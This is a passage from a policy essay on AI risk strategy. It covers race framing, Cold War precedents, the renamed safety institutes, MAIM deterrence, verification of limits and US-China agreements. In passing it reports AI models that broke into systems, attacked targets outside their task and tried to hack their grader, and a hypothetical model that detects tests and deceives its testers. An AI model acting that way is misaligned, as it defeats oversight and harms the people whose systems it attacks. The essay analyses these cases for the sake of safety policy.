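The argument for keeping AI from rogue actors is strong because rivals can share that aim. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enemies. The plan's other aims are harder for rivals to share. A Chinese official might welcome better security for American model weights, but is unlikely to welcome an American effort to widen its lead.

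Biological weapons offer a mixed precedent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states first gave up their programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a treaty. They think the American decision to stop left the world safer. However, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and secretly expanded its programme. A country's self-interested restraint can lead to an agreement, but countries still need to check that the other side complies.

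Security powers also let a government stop a release quickly. If the two Anthropic models had been about to cause a disaster, withdrawing them quickly could have saved many lives. But the Commerce Department didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had prevented serious harm or overreacted to a minor flaw.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of a national security framing depends mostly on how officials describe the threat and what they do about it. If officials fear engineered diseases or loss of control, their precautions will often help other countries. If they mainly fear that China will win the AI race, they are more likely to speed up development and to see Chinese precautions as a trick.

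### Describing a race, choosing one and causing one

People arguing about the "AI race" often conflate three claims: that the United States and China are racing, that racing is good policy, and that talk of a race helps to bring it about. The third claim usually comes from critics.

Describing AI development as a race between the United States and China is partly accurate. Both governments compete over chips, and each wants its companies to do well. But China lets its laboratories give away their models, which is odd in a race for sole control. An essay in Lawfare objects that a race implies a finish line. America's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race. That race clearly ended with the Moon landing, but AI may have no such moment if rivals can match each advance within months. Official language is also an unreliable guide to what governments do. *From Abstract Threats to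 Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China use increasingly similar language about the dangers of AI, but act on it differently because their institutions differ.

Even if the two countries really are in an arms race, it doesn't follow that racing is wise, because an arms race can leave both worse off. The Lawfare essay accepts that American superiority in AI has some value, but not enough to justify abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage would disagree, because they think the prize is enormous. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could help stability. That might be true if the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, since shortening it would leave less time for a fatal mistake, though also less time for alignment research.

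The claim that talk of an AI race creates the race is the hardest to test. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to China's 2017 AI plan. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS then described a historic technological contest in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. Transformer argues that the story has since distorted debate in both countries and undermined cooperation. A contractor has an obvious interest in such a story, but the Chinese plan was real. To show that the talk caused the race, one would need to find decisions officials made because they believed something false about their rival. That is very difficult while the rival's plans are secret, but historians now know much more about two earlier rivals.

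### The missile gap and the German bomb

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* compares the forecasts for 1960 with what the Soviet Union really had:

| Source | Soviet missiles in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA forecast, late 1957 | 100 |
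| CIA forecast, early 1960 | 36 |
| Deployed by the end of 1960 | 2 |

The United States always had at least as many of these missiles deployed as the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. Analysts had estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and people treated this as a forecast of how many it would build. The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates, as did Democrats who wanted to accuse President Eisenhower's administration of weakness. Khrushchev made things worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he was exaggerating, he said the number didn't matter much as long as the Americans believed in Soviet power.

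Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that this mistake hurried the world into an age in which a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The United States was already developing such missiles before the panic, so the fear probably had more effect on how quickly it built them, and how many, than on whether it built them.

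Officials can also underestimate a rival. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) drew on forecasts that two defence secretaries had given Congress, and found that after the missile gap, American officials regularly underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would build. Meanwhile, people had come to believe that the government always exaggerated the threat. Wohlstetter's finding is a good reason not to dismiss every warning about a rival, but it doesn't show whether the Soviet Union would have built so much if the United States had built less.

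The fear of a German atomic bomb was more reasonable. Many of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In June 1942, however, German officials and physicists estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against an all-out effort. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the American scientists were right to go ahead, given how little they knew, but think better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed resources for the rest of the war. The project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, and secrets taken by Soviet spies sped up the Soviet bomb.

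In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had a huge workforce, and the United States was also fighting Japan and had a likely rival in the Soviet Union. The project therefore had other reasons to continue after the German threat that prompted it had gone.

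Some of these mistakes are less likely with AI than with missiles, because anyone can download China's open models and test how good they are. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl described a comfortable American lead, but China's best models are now only months behind. Unreleased models are harder to judge. Belfield and Ruhl cite Missy Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems, who warned that a country could fake advances in AI and push its rivals into chasing abilities that don't exist. A government's intentions are also hard to know. Germany had excellent physicists and chose not to build a bomb as fast as it could, so evidence that China could build superintelligence doesn't show that its leaders have decided to race for it.

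### What happened to the safety institutes

If security language draws attention away from accidents, one might expect to see this effect in the government institutes that study AI risk. Britain and the United States both renamed theirs in 2025.

On 14 February that year, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that future risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore these risks.

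The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a worrying sign that Britain was turning its attention to military uses of frontier AI. Britain could make that shift without reducing its research on loss of control.

The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he kept national security at the centre of the institute's work.

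| Institute | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| British | Tested models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, hacking skills, ability to act alone and safeguards | Continued such tests, added work on crime, published tests of whether models can copy themselves, and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research |
| American | Tested models' biological, hacking and software skills before release, partly with the British institute | Concentrated on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek's |

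In Britain, research on loss of control doesn't seem to have shrunk, and it probably grew. The alignment fund and the tests of self-copying both came within six months of the institute's change of name. In 2026 its testers also found Claude Mythos 5 using fake accounts to push malicious code, one of the clearest warnings yet of an AI system acting against people's wishes. Publications and grants both suggest growth, though they are a rougher measure than staff or budgets. The institute did give up work on bias and free speech, but that work had little to do with either route to catastrophe.

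The American evidence is less clear. The institute's published tests had not concentrated on loss of control before the change, so there was less to cut. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute had removed "AI safety" from the skills it expected of outside research partners. Four months later, the AI Action Plan called for a research programme on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency with the institute's help. The plan doesn't show that the research was done, and the institute's later public work dealt more with hacking, weapons and Chinese models. But the new administration also had economic reasons for wanting less AI regulation, so the shift can't be attributed to security language alone.

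## Which responses fit which danger

A safety institute can test a model for signs of misalignment, but its tests can't show whether a president intends to use the model against a rival. Nearly all the other tools available to governments and laboratories affect both dangers, sometimes reducing one while increasing the other.

### Alignment research and testing

Alignment research and testing before release both reduce accidents directly. But alignment can also make a deliberate attack or a coup easier, unless the system puts the law above its owner's orders. Testing can also help against attacks and coups, because testers can check whether a system is skilled at designing pathogens or secretly loyal to one person.

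In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that alignment research has only recently become worth slowing down for. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it well.

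More time won't help much if the tests are misleading. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose newest model speeds up AI research tenfold. The model can detect when it is being tested, and the testers doubt that they would notice if it were lying. The company uses it anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some employees are worried enough to warn the government but don't know whom to call.

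Wasil and colleagues want the government to place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also recommend regular drills and a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. An auditor who sees the training as well as the finished model has a better chance of catching a dangerous shortcut, and might also notice an executive secretly training a model to obey him.

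### Guarding weights and restricting chips

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so guarding the weights reduces both accidents and attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest ordinary precautions such as locking unattended screens and closing the blinds during internal presentations. They also want companies to give access only to staff who need it and to vet applicants more thoroughly. Strict limits on copying the weights would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere.

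Hendrycks and colleagues want security that stops terrorists and ideological insiders, but not necessarily a superpower's spies. They argue that keeping out those spies could take years and would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Perfect secrecy could also be dangerous, because a rival that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to attack the project.

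Export controls limit how much computing power a rival or a terrorist group can get. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said. Response times could also help verify a chip's location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server at a known location sends a chip a signal and gets a reply within one millisecond, the round trip means the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away.

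Keeping chips from terrorists is much less contentious than keeping them from China. Supporters of controls on China hope that a longer lead will give American laboratories time to be careful. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the safety level a leader can maintain is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose controls raise the lead from 0.1 to 0.2. If enmity stays at 0.5, the safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But if the controls also double enmity to 1, the safety level stays at 0.2.

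The effect of controls on deliberate action is just as uncertain. They might delay a rival's new weapons, but they also widen the leading government's advantage over its rivals, which it could exploit.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in a similar position with AI. A state that races to superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. Whichever they expect, the rivals have reason to sabotage the project, and a state that understands this shouldn't start one. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the resulting stalemate will prevent bids for dominance and, by delaying superintelligence, many accidents.

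The most dangerous project, in their view, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an excellent AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year. They think developers who started a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it.

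Their threat has several levels:

| Level | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages, hack their phones and watch their buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal weights, quietly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or disable data centres and their power plants |
| Physical attack | Bomb data centres or their power plants |
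| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

They expect that states could usually stop before bombing anything. For the deterrent to be stable, several conditions have to hold:

- Rivals can find out what a project is doing and tell it apart from a data centre that only runs chatbots.
- They can disable it. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in.
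- Each side knows that the other is ready to attack and understands the levels, so that it doesn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.
- Advanced chips stay away from extremists whom threats might not deter.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

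The threat wouldn't have to be very reliable. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, a state earned 12 by racing alone and 10 if both sides held back. Suppose a rival can wreck a lone racer's project with probability *q*, which leaves the racer with only 1. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint if

12(1 − *q*) + *q* < 10, which simplifies to *q* > 2/11

A rival whose attack has a one in five chance of success could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. This assumes that the racer knows about the threat and that the rival won't attack a state that is holding back.

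### The objections to MAIM

Rivals may not be able to tell who is racing to build superintelligence, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but they might miss a better algorithm that lets a laboratory leap ahead. More aggressive spying could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent.

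False alarms are a serious problem even if the spies are good. Suppose that one project in 50 is a real bid for superintelligence, and that a rival's spies recognise a real bid 90% of the time but wrongly suspect 10% of harmless projects. In every 50 projects, they would flag an average of 0.9 real bids and 4.9 harmless projects, so about five in six alarms would be false.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, from December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high, which is some evidence of how easily outsiders misjudge these models. A foreign government might have better information than the public, but one that relied on similar estimates would have made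 the same mistake about the leading American models.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies takes little more than an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. They also want inspections, so that governments don't have to rely on spies. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model, without revealing the owner's secrets.

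A second objection is that nobody has agreed on what should trigger an attack. The RAND essay critical of MAIM found no obvious threshold. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that waiting for a full intelligence recursion would be too late, because rivals might then have very little time to detect and stop it.

Recent events strengthen this objection. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI across the industry was starting to build its own successors. If MAIM were already the default, one might expect China to threaten American projects at about this point. Instead, China's leader visited Washington that month and agreed to a dialogue. This doesn't refute the theory, because AI was doing only part of the work of building its successors, and covert sabotage might have gone unnoticed. But it suggests that neither government has a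 clear red line, or at least that neither has told the other where it is.

The third objection concerns escalation. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Quiet sabotage is safer for the attacker but makes a poor warning, because the victim may not notice it. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But it could also lead a government to blame a rival for a fault in its own software.

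In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence doesn't need perfect intelligence or exact red lines, and that the alternatives are worse. Nuclear powers have indeed deterred one another for decades while leaving some red lines vague. But a training run that crosses a line may look like any other run, so it lacks the unmistakable signal of a nuclear explosion. In 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed instead that a country prepare to withstand a rival reaching AGI first. A government that expected to survive coming second would feel less pressure to attack.

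The case that MAIM would prevent accidents is weaker than the case that it would prevent dominance. It might delay an accident that could only happen with superintelligence, but rivals would have no reason to sabotage an ordinary commercial model with a dangerous flaw. Sabotage could also cause an accident. Someone who corrupts a rival's training data wants to produce a weak system, but might instead produce a capable one with worse goals.

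### The calls to slow down

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. He was worried by the faster progress and by the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. Those models had acted as a devoted group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

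He proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some other large AI companies had joined the call.

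In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

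The plan would mainly reduce accidents. It would do less about deliberate action, because it aims to preserve the American lead. It would also suit Anthropic, since a slowdown that binds everyone is less of a threat to a company near the front. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic gave up some privacy in the first step before any competitor had to do the same.

The American government chose a milder measure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight.

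### What Trump and Xi agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government accepted a binding limit on what its laboratories may build.

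The American and Chinese announcements match closely except in their name for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the alert system to Chinese officials a few days earlier. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that those talks did not cover chip controls. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but it also left the main dispute over AI unaddressed. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said at the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

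The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails and that the United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who saw the new controls as a test of the truce between the two countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the day of the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

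Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule could keep an AI system from starting a war by itself, but it would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because people were involved in that operation from the start and believed a false report.

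An incident channel might have helped more. If an American model broke into a Chinese military network, Washington could quickly say that nobody had ordered the intrusion and help stop it. Beijing might not believe the message, just as American officials didn't believe China's truthful denials about the *Yinhe* in 1993. Still, an early explanation with technical evidence would be better than silence.

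The channel has practical gaps. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also can't report an accident it doesn't know about, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own break-ins.

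### A limit that somebody could check

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

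An agreed limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave the two correct words in a short test probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

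Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, because people on the accident side worry most about training that rewards a model for its results.

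A limit agreed between companies would mostly reduce accidents, since a secret government project could ignore it. A limit agreed between states could reduce both dangers, by giving researchers more time and denying any government a decisive lead. But each state would want proof that the other was complying. In the earlier race model with equal states, a government that greatly feared a catastrophe could accept much weaker proof than one that feared it less.

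Hendrycks and colleagues describe several tools that could provide evidence. Satellites can spot undeclared data centres, and tamper-evident cameras can show that declared chips are still in place. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission, or to connect to no more than a set number of other chips.

These tools are good at finding large collections of chips, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which Kaplan wrote had contributed more than anything else to recent gains. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every six months. After two years, a developer could build a forbidden model with a sixteenth of the computing, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller data centres. Diplomats would have to keep tightening the limit, which is hard for them to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,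 Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They think a treaty without verification or a threat of force would fail. A verified limit and MAIM could therefore support each other. Fear of sabotage could give states a reason to accept inspectors, and inspections would lower the risk of sabotage by mistake.

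### One project or several

A single state-run project could end the race between a country's own laboratories. One authority could order a pause without being overtaken by a domestic competitor. But the same authority would control the most powerful AI in the country, perhaps with no independent system to detect or help resist a coup. Hadshar and Davidson opposed merging the laboratories mainly for this reason.

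Suppose, for illustration, that competing laboratories have a 20% chance of causing an accidental catastrophe and a 2% chance of enabling a catastrophic seizure of power. If a merger cut the chance of an accident to 12%, it would lower the total risk only if the chance of a seizure of power stayed below 10%. A supporter of a merger therefore needs some reason to think that it would reduce the risk of an accident by more than it raised the risk of a seizure of power.

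The merger might not even slow the race. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an American project in a remote desert compound, which satellites could easily watch. China might respond by racing harder or attacking. An international project, like the CERN physics laboratory, would alarm rivals less, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it has attracted less interest from policymakers.

A common rule on computing power can provide some of the benefit of a merger. In Gan's model, such a rule greatly slowed development while leaving three laboratories in competition. The companies would also keep some ability to check one another. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be legally challenging, so competing companies may need the government's help to agree on a rule. A common rule still seems the better first choice, and a merger makes sense mainly if rules fail or if separate companies can't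 protect their weights.

### Open or closed

Publishing a model's weights creates a similar conflict. Any researcher can then examine the model's internal workings and may find faults that the company missed or chose not to disclose. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing the weights of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use such weapons.

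Publishing model weights has an advantage when the danger is rivalry between states. A government can't dominate others with a model they all have, so publication shortens leads and weakens the case for a preventive attack. But it also leaves each laboratory less time to be careful before a competitor catches up.

The best downloadable models lag months behind the best closed ones, so outside researchers who depend on downloadable models may miss faults that appear only in newer systems. The delay also gives defenders with early access to closed models about half a year to fix vulnerable software before criminals get similar abilities.

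Companies can share a lot without publishing weights. Reports of failures, such as the 2026 break-ins, help other developers look for the same problem and are of relatively little use to attackers. Embedded evaluators can study a model closely while the weights stay inside the company, though they are a small group and a company might choose friendly ones. A sensible compromise is to publish weights only after tests show that the model adds little to what a terrorist could already do. Safety researchers would then lose access to the models they most need to study, unless companies let more of them work inside.

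### Who may give the orders

Domestic checks limit what any one person can do with an AI system. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers prohibit their systems from helping with coups, let outsiders examine those systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several bodies. A legislature could also require more than one official to approve certain military uses and keep records that a court could inspect.

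These checks can also reduce accidents, because more people watching a project are more likely to notice a fault. They might slow the response to an emergency if everyone had to agree before acting. A project can avoid this by requiring several people's agreement to start a dangerous operation but letting any one of them stop it, much as a junior sailor can halt a landing on an aircraft carrier.

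Checks work best against a small group that acts without wider support. The September accord deals with audits and boards inside companies, which would do little to restrain a president. Even strong constitutional checks wouldn't prevent a first strike that the president, the legislature and the generals all wanted.

### The responses compared

| Response | Effect on accidents | Effect on deliberate action | Overall |
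|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Makes systems safer | Makes an owner's weapon more reliable, unless the system puts the law first | Trades one for the other |
| Testing and outside auditors | Find faults, unless the model sees through the tests | Can reveal weapons skills and secret loyalties | Helps with both |
| Security for model weights | Keeps copies without safeguards from spreading | Stops terrorists, though total secrecy could alarm a rival | Helps with both |
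| Export controls on chips | Give the leader time, but may increase hostility | Delay a rival's weapons, but widen the leader's advantage | Disputed |
| A single state-run project | Ends the domestic race, but may speed up the foreign one | Concentrates power and may provoke an attack | Trades one for the other |
| Deterrence by sabotage | May delay superintelligence, but could damage safety training | May deter a bid for dominance or start a war | Disputed |
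| A verified international limit | Gives safety research more time | Denies every state a decisive lead | Helps with both, if inspectors can check it |
| Crisis and incident channels | Spread warnings quickly | Make misreadings less likely, but don't stop a planned attack | Helps with both, modestly |
| Domestic checks on who commands AI | Put more people in a position to notice faults | Make a coup harder, but not a war with broad support | Helps with both |
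| Publishing model weights | Helps outside researchers, but lets users remove safeguards | Shortens leads between states, but arms terrorists | Trades one for the other |
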